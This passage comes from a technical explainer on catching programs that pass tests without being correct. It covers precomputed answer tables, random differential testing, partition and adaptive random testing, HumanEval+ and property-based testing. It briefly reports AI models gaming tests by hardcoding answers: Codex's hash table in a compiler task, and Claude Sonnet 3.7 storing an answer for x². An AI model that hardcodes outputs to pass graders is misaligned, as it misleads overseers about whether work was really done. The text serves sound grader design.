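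Some tasks explicitly require precomputed answers. IOI's *Contest Rules* (2025) provide for output-only subtasks, in which contestants submit a set of output files instead of a program.

A table can also be complete without listing every answer. Take the task of counting the prime numbers up to n, where n can be as large as 1,000,000,000. A program can store the count at every multiple of 200,000 and work out the rest when it runs:

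```python
STEP = 200_000
COUNTS = [0, 17984, 33860, ...]   # primes up to 0, 200000, 400000, ...

def primes_up_to(n):
    k = n // STEP
    return COUNTS[k] + count_primes(k * STEP + 1, n)
```

For n = 300,000, the program looks up 17,984, the number of primes up to 200,000, finds another 8,013 between 200,001 and 300,000, and returns 25,997. It never examines more than 199,999 numbers, which takes a small fraction of a second in a fast language. The judges may have hoped for a clever counting method, but this program gives the correct answer for every input in the stated range, so no hidden test within that range will make it fail.

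### Table size and the source limit

The largest count in that example, 50,847,534, has eight digits. With a comma, each entry takes at most nine bytes, so the 5,000 entries after the initial 0 take at most 45,000 bytes. Contests limit the length of source code, and a table of this size fits within many of those limits. A table of all billion answers would take nearly 9 gigabytes, which exceeds every contest's limit.

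Codeforces limits source code to 64 kilobytes by default. CEOI's limit was 20 KiB in 2022, and CEOI (2024) raised the default to 50 KiB, though individual tasks can set a different limit. ICPC's *Technical Notes* (2025) for the North America Championship allow 256K bytes. The table below sets aside 4 KiB for the program itself and counts a kilobyte as 1,024 bytes. Its last column packs six yes/no answers into each character, which a 64-character alphabet allows.

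| Contest | Source limit | Eight-digit answers that fit | Gap between checkpoints for inputs up to 1,000,000,000 | Yes/no answers that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEOI 2022 | 20 KiB | 1,820 | about 549,000 | 98,304 |
| CEOI 2024 | 50 KiB | 5,233 | about 191,000 | 282,624 |
| Codeforces | 64 KB | 6,826 | about 146,000 | 368,640 |
| ICPC North America 2025 | 256 KB | 28,672 | about 35,000 | 1,548,288 |

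A contestant can save more space, for instance by storing the increase from each checkpoint to the next, which takes at most six bytes per entry in the prime example instead of nine. Since 64 kilobytes contain 524,288 bits, they can't hold more than that many unrelated yes/no answers. Checkpoints work because the answers to real tasks are seldom unrelated.

The limit also works only if the program can't fetch a table from somewhere else. Codeforces bans network access and any files other than those named in the problem. At the IOI, the memory limit covers the size of the compiled program, so a table stored in the program counts toward it.

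### Setting a task that a table can't solve

Hidden inputs expose a table only if the valid inputs far outnumber the answers that a program can store or quickly rebuild. In the largest-run task with lists of one to four integers from −9 to 9, every answer lies between −9 and 36, so one character can represent it. A complete table then takes 137,560 characters, one per list. This is too long for Codeforces but fits easily within the ICPC limit, where the table would be a correct solution. Allowing a fifth element raises the number of lists to 2,613,659, about ten times what the ICPC limit can hold in this form.

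The hidden tests have to use the larger range. If the statement allows lists of 100,000 elements but every hidden list has four small elements, the table with 137,560 answers still passes, which is now a false acceptance because the table can't handle the larger lists.

Widening the range of a single number is the easiest change, but checkpoints can still work after it. If n can reach 10¹² in the prime task, 5,000 checkpoints are 200 million apart, and the program has a thousand times as many numbers to examine. The change also hurts honest solvers, because a simple, correct program that was fast enough for a billion may now run out of time, and larger numbers cause overflow bugs like namespace_std's. That is fair if the task is meant to test efficiency, but not if it is only meant to test whether the solver understood the problem.

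Richer inputs usually work better, because each added element multiplies the possibilities, but they don't help if a small table still covers every case. For example, asking for the number of primes between a and b roughly squares the number of inputs, but two lookups in the old table still answer it. A list whose order affects the result is much harder to reduce to table lookups. In interactive problems, the judges' program exchanges messages with the submission, and ICPC rules let it choose each new input in response to earlier outputs to expose errors. Richer inputs also give honest solvers more to read and more special cases to handle, and the judges need a more careful validator.

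A source limit directly restricts the size of a table of stored answers, and it hardly affects honest solvers when the solution is short. The correct largest-run function, for example, is under 200 bytes. The limit mainly affects people who paste in large libraries or write in a verbose language. It works poorly for large software projects, where genuine code can be longer than stored answers. In the SpecBench compiler task, Codex's hash table was shorter than its genuine compiler, so a limit on the number of lines would have excluded the genuine compiler first.

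## Testing on fresh random inputs

Contest judges prepare their secret tests in advance and run the same ones on every submission. An evaluator can instead wait until a program is finished and then draw inputs at random, so that nobody could have stored the answers beforehand. The evaluator doesn't know the answers either, so it takes a second program to compute them.

### The procedure

The generator and validator from the contest example still work here. The new parts are a reference solution and a loop that compares its answers with the submission's.

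```python
def reference(xs):
    n = len(xs)
    return max(sum(xs[i:j]) for i in range(n) for j in range(i + 1, n + 1))

def first_failure(program, length, seeds):
    for seed in seeds:
        xs = generate(length, -10, 10, seed)
        assert valid(xs)
        expected = reference(xs)
        if program(list(xs)) != expected:
            return seed, xs, expected
    return None
```

A list of 10 elements has 55 runs to add up, and a list of 100,000 has about five billion, so the reference is far too slow for the longest valid lists. However, a reader can quickly see that it follows the task statement. Differential testing means comparing two programs on the same inputs. A real grader would also run the submission in a separate process with a time limit, count a crash as a failure, and keep the reference out of the solver's reach, since a submission that could import the reference could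 pass by calling it.

A seed is a number that determines which inputs the generator produces. The evaluator should pick the seeds after the solver has finished, because a solver who knew both the generator and the seeds could reproduce the inputs. Recording the seeds lets anyone recreate a failing input later, and saving the input itself keeps it available even if the random-number library changes. When several programs compete, they should all get the same seeds so that none benefits from easier tests. Using new seeds in the next round keeps the suite from becoming less effective with reuse, as a fixed hidden suite does.

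### How many tests are enough

Let p be a program's failure rate, the probability that it is wrong on one input drawn from a given generator. It passes one test with probability 1 − p. If the inputs are drawn independently, it passes n tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is the chance that the evaluator misses the bug. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, n has to satisfy

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

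For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is about −3, so the evaluator needs about 3/p tests for a 95% chance and about 4.6/p for a 99% chance.

Suppose the generator for the largest-run task draws lists of two integers uniformly from −10 to 10, so there are 21² = 441 possible lists. The table program fails on 419 of them. It is right only on [2, 3], which it has stored, and on the 21 lists whose largest element is 0, where its default answer happens to be correct. The table-with-fallback program fails on 99 of the 100 lists with two positive numbers, because it has stored the answer for the other one. The program with the all-negative bug fails on the 100 lists with two negative numbers. The positives-only program never fails, because a list of two numbers cannot have a negative number between two positive ones.

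Lists of three numbers are long enough to make the positives-only program fail. It fails when the middle number is −k, with k from 0 to 9, and both outer numbers are greater than k. Each k gives (10 − k)² failing lists, so 100 + 81 + … + 1 = 385 of the 9,261 possible lists fail.

| Program | Failure rate, length 2 | Tests for 95% | Failure rate, length 3 | Tests for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 419/441 (95.0%) | 1 | 8,929/9,261 (96.4%) | 1 |
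| Table with fallback | 99/441 (22.4%) | 12 | 3,585/9,261 (38.7%) | 7 |
| Positives only | 0 | no number is enough | 385/9,261 (4.2%) | 71 |
| All-negative bug | 100/441 (22.7%) | 12 | 1,000/9,261 (10.8%) | 27 |

Both programs with stored answers fail almost immediately, and storing more answers would hardly help. A hundred extra entries for lists of length 3 would lower the failure rate by at most 1.1 percentage points.

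Whether random tests catch the other two programs depends on the generator. Longer lists expose the positives-only program but make the all-negative bug harder to find, because a long list is seldom entirely negative. On lists of ten numbers, each test triggers the bug with probability (10/21)¹⁰, or about 0.0006, so the evaluator needs about 5,000 tests for a 95% chance of finding it. A thousand tests would miss it 55% of the time. A non-uniform generator that deliberately produces some all-negative lists would find it much sooner.

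The formula can also be used to estimate a program's failure rate from its test results. If a program passes 1,000 random tests, its failure rate is probably below 0.3%, since a program with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing them all. But this estimate applies only to inputs from the same generator. For example, the positives-only program would pass a million tests on lists of two numbers.

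### Patches that fitted their tests

Automatic program repair had trouble with overfitted code well before language models wrote much software. A repair tool tries edits to a buggy program until it passes its tests. The resulting patch may satisfy the tests without fixing the bug.

In 2015, Smith, Barr and colleagues ran two automatic repair tools, GenProg and TrpAutoRepair, on 778 buggy programs from an introductory C course for *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* The tools worked with the instructor's tests, and the researchers then ran every patch that passed those tests on a second suite. The median patch from each tool passed 75% of the second suite. That suite had only six to ten tests per assignment, and they weren't random. The researchers generated them by running KLEE, a program that works out which inputs lead to each branch of the code, on the instructor's solution. The students'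 own fixes also overfitted, and the tools did no worse.

GenProg's developers reported fixing 55 of 105 defects in larger C programs. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) found a correct patch for only 2. For 37 of the 55, none of the reported patches gave the right outputs on the tests, because some of the test scripts checked only that the program exited normally. Of the 110 patches that did give the right outputs, 104 amounted to deleting part of the program.

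For each wrong patch, Qi and colleagues had a test that exposed it, often one they had written by hand. When they added these tests and reran GenProg on the defects it had patched wrongly, it produced no patches. *Test Case Generation for Program Repair* (2017) describes a similar outcome on 224 Java bugs, where automatically generated tests changed some patches but were not effective at turning wrong ones into correct ones. Someone who adds random tests to a grader should therefore expect some scores to fall, but shouldn't assume that the solver will then solve the task.

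Ye, Martinez and Monperrus (2019), in *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale*, measured how many wrong patches random tests expose. They collected 381 patches for Java programs that other researchers had read and judged wrong. For each bug, they used the human-written fix as the reference and generated tests from it with Randoop and EvoSuite, using 30 seeds for each tool. They discarded tests that failed on the reference in any of three runs, because such tests give unstable results. The remaining tests exposed 274 of the 381 patches, or 72%.

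Randoop, which generates tests at random, exposed 118 wrong patches (31%) with about 4.3 million tests. EvoSuite exposed 248 (65%) with about 200,000, because it starts from random tests and evolves them to reach more branches of the code. Some of the difference arose because Randoop failed to produce any tests in 31% of its runs. Neither did well on Closure, a project whose inputs are complicated data structures, and together they exposed only 9 of its 37 wrong patches. As in the largest-run figures, a bug's failure rate under the chosen generator matters more than the number of tests.

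Ye and colleagues also used random tests to check 257 patches that earlier researchers had accepted as correct. They found ten that were wrong, and the original researchers agreed on all ten. Two of the ten inserted the right statement a line or two too early, a mistake that exhausted the program's memory on some inputs but that a reader of the code would be unlikely to notice.

### HumanEval with eighty times the tests

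HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python tasks widely used to score language models, has fewer than ten tests per task on average. In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) used a system called EvalPlus to raise the average to 764 and named the expanded set HumanEval+.

EvalPlus first shows ChatGPT the reference solution and some existing tests, and asks for about 30 difficult inputs. It makes small random changes to these inputs, such as adding 1 to a number or repeating an element of a list, then changes the results further. To keep the inputs valid, Liu and colleagues wrote conditions, such as n > 0, for 83 of the tasks. The reference solution supplies the expected outputs. Because the inputs are random variations on chosen examples rather than independent draws, the 3/p rule doesn't apply to them directly.

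GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, or from 145 solved tasks to 125. ChatGPT's fell from 73.2% to 63.4%. The paper's headline reductions of up to 19.3–28.9% are relative to the original scores and are the worst cases among 26 models. Phind-CodeLlama, an open model, went from two points behind ChatGPT to almost four points ahead, so HumanEval's weak tests had inflated some scores more than others.

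The paper's main example of a newly exposed error is an ordinary bug rather than a hardcoded answer. ChatGPT had to return the sorted common elements of two lists. Its code sorted them correctly, then converted the result to a set to remove duplicates, but a Python set doesn't preserve order. Small numbers often come out sorted anyway, and the code passed all of HumanEval's own tests. It failed when both lists were [6, 8, 1]. EvalPlus found many such partially correct solutions, but we can't tell from the scores how many failures, if any, came from hardcoded answers.

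Most of the 764 tests were redundant. Liu and colleagues picked about 16 per task, mainly by keeping tests that had caught other models' wrong programs. GPT-4 scored 78.0% on this smaller suite, close to its score on the full one. An evaluator who has to grade millions of attempts can run the compute-intensive random search once and keep only the tests that exposed wrong programs, but the suite is then fixed again.

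The same group later extended MBPP, a collection of 974 Python tasks with three tests each, into MBPP+. *The Perplexity Paradox* (2026) lists MBPP+ and HumanEval+ as efforts to reduce false acceptances.

### When the detection rate levels off

Contest problems are harder to test than HumanEval problems. In *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected 1,840 contest problems and about 37 wrong human submissions for each. They generated random inputs, computed the answers with a correct solution and counted how many wrong submissions failed. On the problems from AtCoder, a Japanese contest site, 100 random tests caught 82.85% of the wrong submissions on average, but they caught every wrong submission on only 21.89% of the problems.

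Adding more tests helped less and less. Ma and colleagues attribute this to correlation between tests. Many random inputs expose the same errors, so 100 tests catch fewer errors than 100 independent ones would. They derive an approximate upper limit, below 100%, that holds however many tests are added.

There is no such ceiling for a single program with a failure rate above zero, because the chance that n independent tests all miss it shrinks toward zero as n grows. The plateau comes from averaging over many programs, some of which the generator never or rarely makes fail. The four wrong programs for the largest-run task show this effect. On lists of two numbers, a few dozen tests almost certainly expose three of them, but the average detection rate then stays at 75% however many tests are added, because the positives-only program can't fail on such lists. Moving to lists of three numbers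 raises the ceiling to 100%. An evaluator who sees the detection rate flatten should change the generator before running more tests from the old one.

On a smaller set of 270 recent problems, 50 random inputs caught 81.07% of wrong submissions, and 50 EvalPlus-style inputs caught 71.12%. Ma and colleagues' method, in which a language model studies correct and incorrect submissions before writing the generators, caught 90.62%.

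Their check of LiveCodeBench, a benchmark that also pairs generated inputs with reference solutions, suggests that such tests still miss many errors. They took programs written by language models that had passed the benchmark's private tests and submitted them to the contest site LeetCode, whose judge found errors in 20% of the programs for medium problems and 40% of those for hard ones.

### The price of a reference solution

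This method depends on a correct reference solution. If the reference is wrong on some input, the grader rejects every correct program tested on that input and accepts wrong programs that share the mistake. Liu and colleagues rewrote HumanEval's reference solutions, compared the new ones with the originals, and found defects in 18 of the 164 originals (11%). Ten had faulty logic, five mishandled edge cases such as an empty list, and three were too slow.

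One of the ten faulty reference solutions checks whether a date is valid. Because its author left out a pair of brackets, Python applies the rule "no day above 30" to every month, and the function rejects December 31. None of HumanEval's own tests included such a date. Random testing against this reference would have regularly rejected correct solutions, since any generator that draws dates will soon produce a 31st.

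A correct reference can also cause false rejections. Ye and colleagues found six among the 257 patches that earlier researchers had accepted. In one, the generator produced a negative accuracy threshold, which makes no sense but broke no written rule. In another, the patch computed a logarithm that differed from the reference's in the last digit or two. The reference, written by a human programmer, used stored, precalculated values for small inputs. A stricter validator would have prevented the first false rejection, and a small tolerance for decimals would have prevented the second.

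The reported false rejection rate is 2.3%, or 6 of 257. That is too low an estimate for independently written programs, because 160 of the 257 patches were identical to the human fix apart from formatting and comments and could hardly fail. Excluding those and the ten patches that really were wrong gives 6 of 87, or about 7%.

Sometimes no trusted reference solution exists, especially when developers invent new tasks for training. In *X-Coder* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), language models wrote the tasks, the solutions and the tests. A model generated some of the test inputs by writing code with CYaRon, a library for building contest test data. The researchers ran several candidate solutions on each input and took the most common answer as the expected output. With eight candidates, this gave the right answer 94.7% of the time on TACO, an existing collection of contest problems. In a human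 audit of 150 of the invented tasks, the accuracy was 87.3%.

These error rates are high for an all-or-nothing grader. If 5.3% of the expected outputs were wrong, independently of each other, only about a third of 20-test suites would be free of errors, and the rest would reject every correct program. Wu and colleagues instead set the reward to the share of tests passed, so one wrong expected output in 20 lowers a correct program's reward by only 5%. Voting can also fail when candidates make the same mistake. If five of eight candidates had the all-negative bug, the vote would make 0 the official answer for [-2, -7].

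*Solvita* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) has a language model write the generator, validator and checker with Codeforces' testlib library. The system also chooses a reference solver, which must reproduce all the sample outputs in the problem statement. It then separately checks the expected outputs for the generated inputs, and discards the whole suite if too few pass. The second check is needed because an incorrect solver can reproduce the sample outputs, as the program with the all-negative bug would for the largest-run task.

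A slow reference also limits the size of the inputs. The one for the largest-run task can comfortably handle lists of a few hundred elements but not 100,000, so it can't help find a program that breaks only on long lists. One solution is to check a fast reference against the slow one on many short lists, then use the fast one to compute answers for the long lists. A narrow range of values can also hide bugs. With numbers from −10 to 10, even the longest valid list adds up to at most a million, so the tests won't reveal that a program storing its sums in 32 bits can overflow on larger values.

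## Where to aim random inputs

A tester who thinks to try an all-negative list can find the all-negative bug in one test, while a generator that draws every input with equal probability can need thousands if the lists are long. Researchers have tried to improve on uniform draws by dividing the inputs into classes and testing each class, or by spreading the tests apart, but both methods help less often than one might expect.

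### Dividing the inputs into classes

Partition testing divides the valid inputs into non-overlapping classes and tests at least one input from each. The classes can come from the task statement, such as lists with and without negative numbers, or from the code, such as the inputs that follow one path through it. One test per class would be enough if the program were right on every input in the class or wrong on every one. Classes are rarely that uniform, so the evaluator draws inputs at random within each.

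With n uniform draws, the chance of seeing at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the program's failure rate. For partition testing, let pᵢ be the failure rate within class i and nᵢ the number of tests from that class. The chance of at least one failure is then

1 − ∏ (1 − pᵢ)^nᵢ,

where ∏ means multiplying over all the classes. Suppose there are 100 possible inputs, the program is wrong on 8 of them, and the evaluator can afford two tests.

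| Source of the two tests | Location of the 8 wrong inputs | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 inputs | anywhere | 0.154 |
| One from each half (50 and 50) | 4 in each half | 0.154 |
| One from each half (50 and 50) | all in one half | 0.160 |
| One from each class (10 and 90) | all in the small class | 0.80 |
| One from each class (10 and 90) | all in the large class | 0.089 |

Splitting the inputs into halves can't hurt, but it hardly helps. The unequal classes can help a lot or hurt, because half of the tests go to a tenth of the inputs. *A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing Strategies* (Nair, James and colleagues, 1998) gives a formula for the equivalent failure rate, which is the rate at which uniform draws would work as well as the split tests. It is 1 − ∏ (1 − pᵢ)^(nᵢ/n), where pᵢ is the failure rate in class i and nᵢ is how many of the n tests go to that class.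 The program actually fails on 8% of inputs. With two tests, its equivalent rate is 55% if the wrong inputs are all in the small class and 4.5% if they are all in the large class.

### Simulations that favored random testing

In two late-1970s books on software testing, Myers called random testing probably the poorest method of all, while Thayer and colleagues recommended it for a program's final tests (Chen, Tse and Yu, 2001, *Proportional sampling strategy*). Duran and Ntafos compared it with partition testing in a 1984 simulation. For partition testing, they created 25 or 50 classes of random sizes and took one test from each. Each class had a 2% chance of a failure rate above 98%, and otherwise had a failure rate below 4.9%. Such classes are close to ideal for partition testing, yet partition testing was only slightly better than the same number of uniformly random tests. On average,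 32 random tests were as effective as 25 tests from separate classes. Since random testing saves the work of devising classes, Duran and Ntafos concluded that it may often be more cost-effective.

Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, found this result counterintuitive and tried to overturn it. They varied the number of classes, the number of tests per class, and how many classes had high failure rates. Partition testing always did better, but random testing remained at least 80% as effective. Making the classes more uniform changed little.

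Simple arithmetic explains part of this. Suppose there are K classes of equal size, and the program is wrong on every input in one class and right everywhere else. One test per class is certain to find the bug. K uniform draws all miss the bad class with probability (1 − 1/K)^K, which approaches 1/e, or 37%, as K grows. For large K, random testing therefore finds the bug about 63% of the time, even though the bug fills exactly one class.

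Partition testing gained a larger advantage only when Hamlet and Taylor put failures in classes that uniform draws seldom reach. In one experiment, they used 24 of these hidden classes and one exposed class, whose failure rate they adjusted to keep the program's overall failure rate constant. When the overall rate was low, partition testing was clearly better if each hidden class had at least a 1% chance of failing on every input. If the chance was only 0.1%, random testing was significantly better, because partition testing spent most of its tests on classes without failures.

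Hamlet and Taylor concluded that dividing inputs into classes is worthwhile when it directs more tests to places where failures are likely. They proposed "suspicion testing", which gives extra tests to routines that have a history of failure, were changed late, or were written by a project's least experienced programmer. They also warned against treating success on a few well-chosen tests as proof of reliability. Passing one test in each of 100 classes gives high confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 25.

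### Sampling in proportion to size

Weyuker and Jeng (1991), in *Analyzing partition testing strategies*, compared partition testing with random testing using a formal model instead of simulations. Both methods had the same total number of tests, and partition testing drew inputs uniformly within each class. Partition testing could be better or worse than random testing, depending on whether the inputs the program got wrong were concentrated in a class that received enough tests. But when the classes were of equal size and received equal numbers of tests, partition testing was never worse.

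Chen and Yu (1994), in *On the relationship between partition and random testing*, extended the analysis, and their work showed that classes of different sizes are just as safe if the number of tests from each class is proportional to its size. The proof takes one line. If class i contains a share wᵢ of all inputs and gets nwᵢ of the n tests, the chance of missing the bug is

∏ (1 − pᵢ)^(nwᵢ) ≤ (∑ wᵢ(1 − pᵢ))ⁿ = (1 − p)ⁿ,

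because a weighted geometric mean is never larger than the corresponding arithmetic mean. The right-hand side is the chance that n uniform draws miss the bug. The two sides are equal only when every class has the same failure rate.

In the example with classes of 10 and 90, a proportional allocation needs at least ten tests, one from the small class and nine from the large one. Ten uniform draws detect the bug with probability 0.566. The proportional tests detect it with probability 0.80 if all the wrong inputs are in the small class and 0.567 if they are all in the large one. Proportional allocation gives the evaluator much of the possible gain and is never less likely to detect a bug than the same number of uniform draws.

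In 2000, Chen and Yu proved that no other allocation offers this guarantee for every program. When exact proportions would require fractions of a test, Chen, Tse and Yu recommend approximating them by taking one test from each class, then repeatedly giving the next test to the class with the smallest share of its inputs tested. With ten tests and classes of 10 and 90 inputs, this again gives one test to the smaller class and nine to the larger.

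The guarantee does not specify the size of the gain. Chen, Tse and Yu summarize an experiment with deliberately inserted errors in which dividing the inputs into equal classes and running one test in each improved on random testing by about 7.5% on average. The gains ranged from statistically insignificant to 27%. Ntafos objected in 1998 that proportional allocation forces the stronger method to imitate the weaker one. Chen, Tse and Yu replied that they had called the method safe, not optimal, and that it still guarantees a test in small classes that random draws might miss. In *On comparisons of random, partition, and proportional partition testing* (2001), Ntafos summarized the early studies as finding no significant advantage for partition testing, while Nair and colleagues had argued that some of the earlier conclusions about its inefficiency were wrong.

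Part of the disagreement is about where bugs are likely to be. Gutjahr showed in 1999 that if the classes' failure rates are uncertain and independent, with the same expected value, partition testing with k classes can be up to k times as likely as random testing to find a failure. Suppose the class of 10 and the class of 90 each have a 10% chance of being wrong on every input. One test from each class finds a failure with probability 0.19. Two uniform draws find one with probability only 0.116, because both usually come from the class of 90.

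This assumption is often reasonable for cases taken from a task statement. A programmer can forget the all-negative case whether it covers half of the inputs or one in a thousand. It then makes more sense to give each case the same number of tests than to allocate tests in proportion to the share of inputs each case covers. For lists of ten numbers, proportional allocation would give the all-negative case about one test in 1,700. Proportional allocation is better when the evaluator has convenient classes but no reason to suspect any of them.

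### Spreading the tests apart

Taking one test from each of many equal classes also spreads the tests over the input space. Adaptive random testing spreads them without fixed classes. In *Adaptive Random Testing*, Chen, Leung and Mak (2004) start with one random input. For each later test, they draw ten random candidates, measure each one's distance to its nearest earlier test, and run the candidate with the largest distance. They discard the other nine and repeat until the program fails.

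```python
import math

def next_test(executed, draw, k=10):
    candidates = [draw() for _ in range(k)]
    return max(candidates, key=lambda c:
               min(math.dist(c, t) for t in executed))
```

For example, if the earlier tests were [0, 0] and [8, 8], the candidate [7, 6] would be about 2.2 from the nearest earlier test and [-9, 9] would be about 12.7 away, so the function would choose [-9, 9].

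The method assumes that the inputs a program gets wrong are clustered. Chen, Leung and Mak give the example of a program that takes two numbers from 0 to 10 and checks whether their sum is greater than 3 when it should check for 4. The inputs it gets wrong form a diagonal strip across the square of possible inputs. If the program passes on (2.2, 2.2), there is little point in trying (2.1, 2.1) next. But if the inputs it gets wrong are scattered over the square, a pass on one input is almost no evidence about its neighbors, so spreading out the tests has little benefit.

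The researchers inserted errors into 12 short numerical programs, which then failed on about 0.03% to 0.18% of inputs. For each program, they averaged the number of tests needed to find the first failure over 3,000 runs. Adaptive random testing reduced this average by 34% to 52% for nine programs, by 11% for another and by less than 2% for the other two. The largest reduction was from 1,431 tests to 686.

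These counts leave out the time spent choosing tests. The function compares every candidate with every earlier test, so the number of distance calculations grows with the square of the number of tests. For the program with the largest saving, choosing 686 tests takes about 2.3 million distance calculations and saves 744 runs of the program. That is worthwhile if each run takes a minute but not if it takes a microsecond.

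### The cost of choosing well

Arcuri and Briand (2011), in *Adaptive random testing*, argued that calculating the distances between test inputs takes too long for adaptive random testing to be practical in most situations. They ran nearly ten trillion tests on 3,727 programs with small artificial errors. On a program that classifies triangles, ordinary random testing found failures within milliseconds, while adaptive random testing took prohibitively long. Even when the number of tests was fixed and small enough to keep the distance calculations manageable, adaptive random testing was only slightly more likely than ordinary random testing to find a failure.

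Arcuri and Briand also criticized earlier studies for relying on simulations or on programs with unreasonably high failure rates. Adaptive random testing compares less favorably with random testing when failures are rarer. If a program fails on one input in a million, random testing needs a million tests on average to find a failure. Adaptive random testing might halve that number, but choosing 500,000 tests would take about 1.25 trillion distance calculations.

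Meyer (2011), in *Testing insights*, rejected the evidence because it came from artificial errors. His group uses the AutoTest tool to look for programmers' real mistakes, with contracts (conditions written into the code) as the oracle. He wrote that he would disbelieve any insight about testing based on inserted faults until he saw evidence to the contrary. His objection also applies to the supporters' evidence, since Chen, Leung and Mak inserted the errors in their 12 programs too. It is weaker against the point about computing time, because the number of distance calculations depends on how many tests the evaluator runs, not on where the bugs came from.

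Later researchers reduced the computation needed to choose each test. *VPP-ART* (Huang, Cui and colleagues, 2021) organizes the earlier tests by their distances from chosen reference points, so that a search for the nearest one doesn't have to examine them all. This can't make the tests much better at finding failures than the original method's. *PSALM* (2025) adapts proportional sampling to metamorphic testing, where an evaluator chooses groups of related inputs, and proves that the adapted version is never worse than random selection.

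The same trade-off applies to any method that analyzes a program or its specification before choosing a test. In *On the Efficiency of Automated Testing*, Böhme and Paul assume that inputs fall into classes that a program handles either entirely correctly or entirely incorrectly, and examine how much efficiency a systematic method loses as its analysis takes longer. Duran and Ntafos's figures suggest a rough limit. If 32 random tests are as good as 25 from separate classes, the tests from classes are worthwhile only if each takes less than 1.28 times as long as a random one, including the time spent devising the classes. A grader can use the same classes for thousands of submissions to a task, so deriving them from the task statement adds little time per submission. Adaptive random testing can't spread its work this way if it selects new tests for every submission.

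### Stored answers and forgotten cases

The four wrong programs for the largest-run task show which kinds of bugs make this effort worthwhile. The 9,261 possible lists of three integers from −10 to 10 can be divided into three classes: 1,000 with only negative numbers, 1,100 with a zero or negative number between two positive ones, and the remaining 7,161. The table compares three uniform draws with one draw from each class.

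| Program | Chance of detection, uniform draws | Chance of detection, one draw per class |
|---|---|---|
| Table | over 99.9% | 100% |
| Table with fallback | 77% | 64% |
| Positives only | 12% | 35% |
| All-negative bug | 29% | 100% |

The table program is wrong on almost every input, so aiming the tests adds nothing. The table-with-fallback program is harder to catch when tests are aimed by class, because its fallback is right on every all-negative list, which wastes one of the three tests. This matters only when there are very few tests. With 30 tests, both methods catch this program more than 99.9% of the time.

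The gain is larger and lasts longer for a program that fails only in one small part of the input space. The positives-only program is wrong on 4.2% of all lists but on 35% of those in the second class, which contains all its failures. Ten tests from each of the three classes have a 98.7% chance of catching it, compared with 72% for 30 uniform draws. To reach 95%, the evaluator needs 7 tests per class, or 21 in total, instead of 71 uniform draws.

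These classes look good partly because the four bugs are already known. Hamlet and Taylor compare choosing classes this way to shooting an arrow and then painting the target around it. An evaluator who hasn't seen the submissions could still derive both classes from the task statement, by asking what happens when every run has a negative sum and whether the best run can cross a negative number. But the evaluator will sometimes miss a case, and partition testing with an equal number of tests per class can then do worse than random testing.

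Combining the methods limits this risk. With 15 uniform draws and 5 tests from each class, the chance of catching the positives-only program is about 94%. If the classes turn out to be useless, the evaluator still has the full benefit of the 15 uniform draws.

Some hardcoding also affects only a small part of the input space. For example, Claude Sonnet 3.7 stored an answer for x² in its integration routine without checking the range. A generator that draws functions uniformly at random would seldom pick x², so it could miss the stored answer for a long time. But the evaluator knows the visible tests and can generate new inputs from them by changing one part of each input at a time. Keeping x² and changing the range exposes the stored answer immediately.

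## Checking properties that every correct output has

When a task has no reference solution, or only one that is too slow for large inputs, an evaluator can check for a property that every correct output has. For example, in the largest-run task, the result can't be smaller than the largest element, because a single element is also a run. A reader can see this from the task statement without working out the answer for any list.

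Property-based testing means checking such statements on many generated inputs. *QuickCheck* (Claessen and Hughes, 2000) introduced it with a Haskell tool of about 300 lines. *How to Specify It!* (Hughes, 2020), a guide to writing properties, cites a list of more than 50 reimplementations of the tool in 36 languages. The standard one for Python is Hypothesis.

### Finding a counterexample and shrinking it

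The evaluator writes the property as a short test and chooses a generator. QuickCheck and Hypothesis both run the test on 100 random inputs by default. An input that breaks the property is a counterexample. The following Hypothesis test checks that the largest run is never smaller than the sum of the whole list:

```python
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

@given(st.lists(st.integers(-10, 10), min_size=1))
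def test_at_least_total(xs):
    assert program(xs) >= sum(xs)
```

Here `program` is the submission, and `min_size=1` keeps out the empty list, which the task doesn't allow.

Random counterexamples can be long, even when only a few elements cause the failure. Andy Gill, an early user of QuickCheck, extended it to look for smaller inputs that also fail, which programmers now call shrinking. Hughes describes shrinking as a greedy search that removes list elements and moves numbers toward zero.

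Suppose the positives-only program fails the test above on [4, 7, -2, 6], where it returns 11 although the sum is 15. A simple shrinker first tries removing each element, then tries replacing each number with 0 or with half its value rounded toward zero. Whenever a smaller list also breaks the property, the shrinker keeps that list and starts again from it.

| Successful change | List | Program's result | Sum |
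|---|---|---|---|
| (original) | [4, 7, -2, 6] | 11 | 15 |
| Remove 4 | [7, -2, 6] | 7 | 11 |
| Halve 7 | [3, -2, 6] | 6 | 7 |
| Replace -2 with 0 | [3, 0, 6] | 6 | 9 |
| Halve 3 | [1, 0, 6] | 6 | 7 |
| Halve 6 | [1, 0, 3] | 3 | 4 |
| Halve 3 | [1, 0, 1] | 1 | 2 |

The table leaves out the changes that made the failure disappear. For instance, removing -2 from [7, -2, 6] gives [7, 6], for which the program correctly returns 13. None of the changes to [1, 0, 1] produces another failure, so the search stops. The final list is easier to read than the original and shows that the program fails even when only a zero separates two positive numbers.

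A shrinker can turn a valid input into an invalid one, so the validator has to check the smaller inputs too. Hughes ran into this with search trees, which store keys in sorted order. Shrinking one key from 1 to 0 produced a tree with the same key twice.

A passing test can also be weak evidence if most of its inputs are too easy. Claessen and Hughes checked that inserting a number into a sorted list gives a sorted list. QuickCheck generated random lists and discarded the unsorted ones. Long random lists are rarely sorted, so in one run only 19 of the 100 remaining lists had more than one element. They recommend generating sorted lists directly instead of filtering random ones.

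### How much a property pins down

The weakest properties restrict only the format of the output, for example by requiring an integer. An invariant restricts its content, for example by requiring the result to be at least the largest element. A round trip applies an operation and then its inverse, for example by compressing a file, decompressing it and comparing the result with the original. The largest-run task has no round trip because many lists share the same answer.

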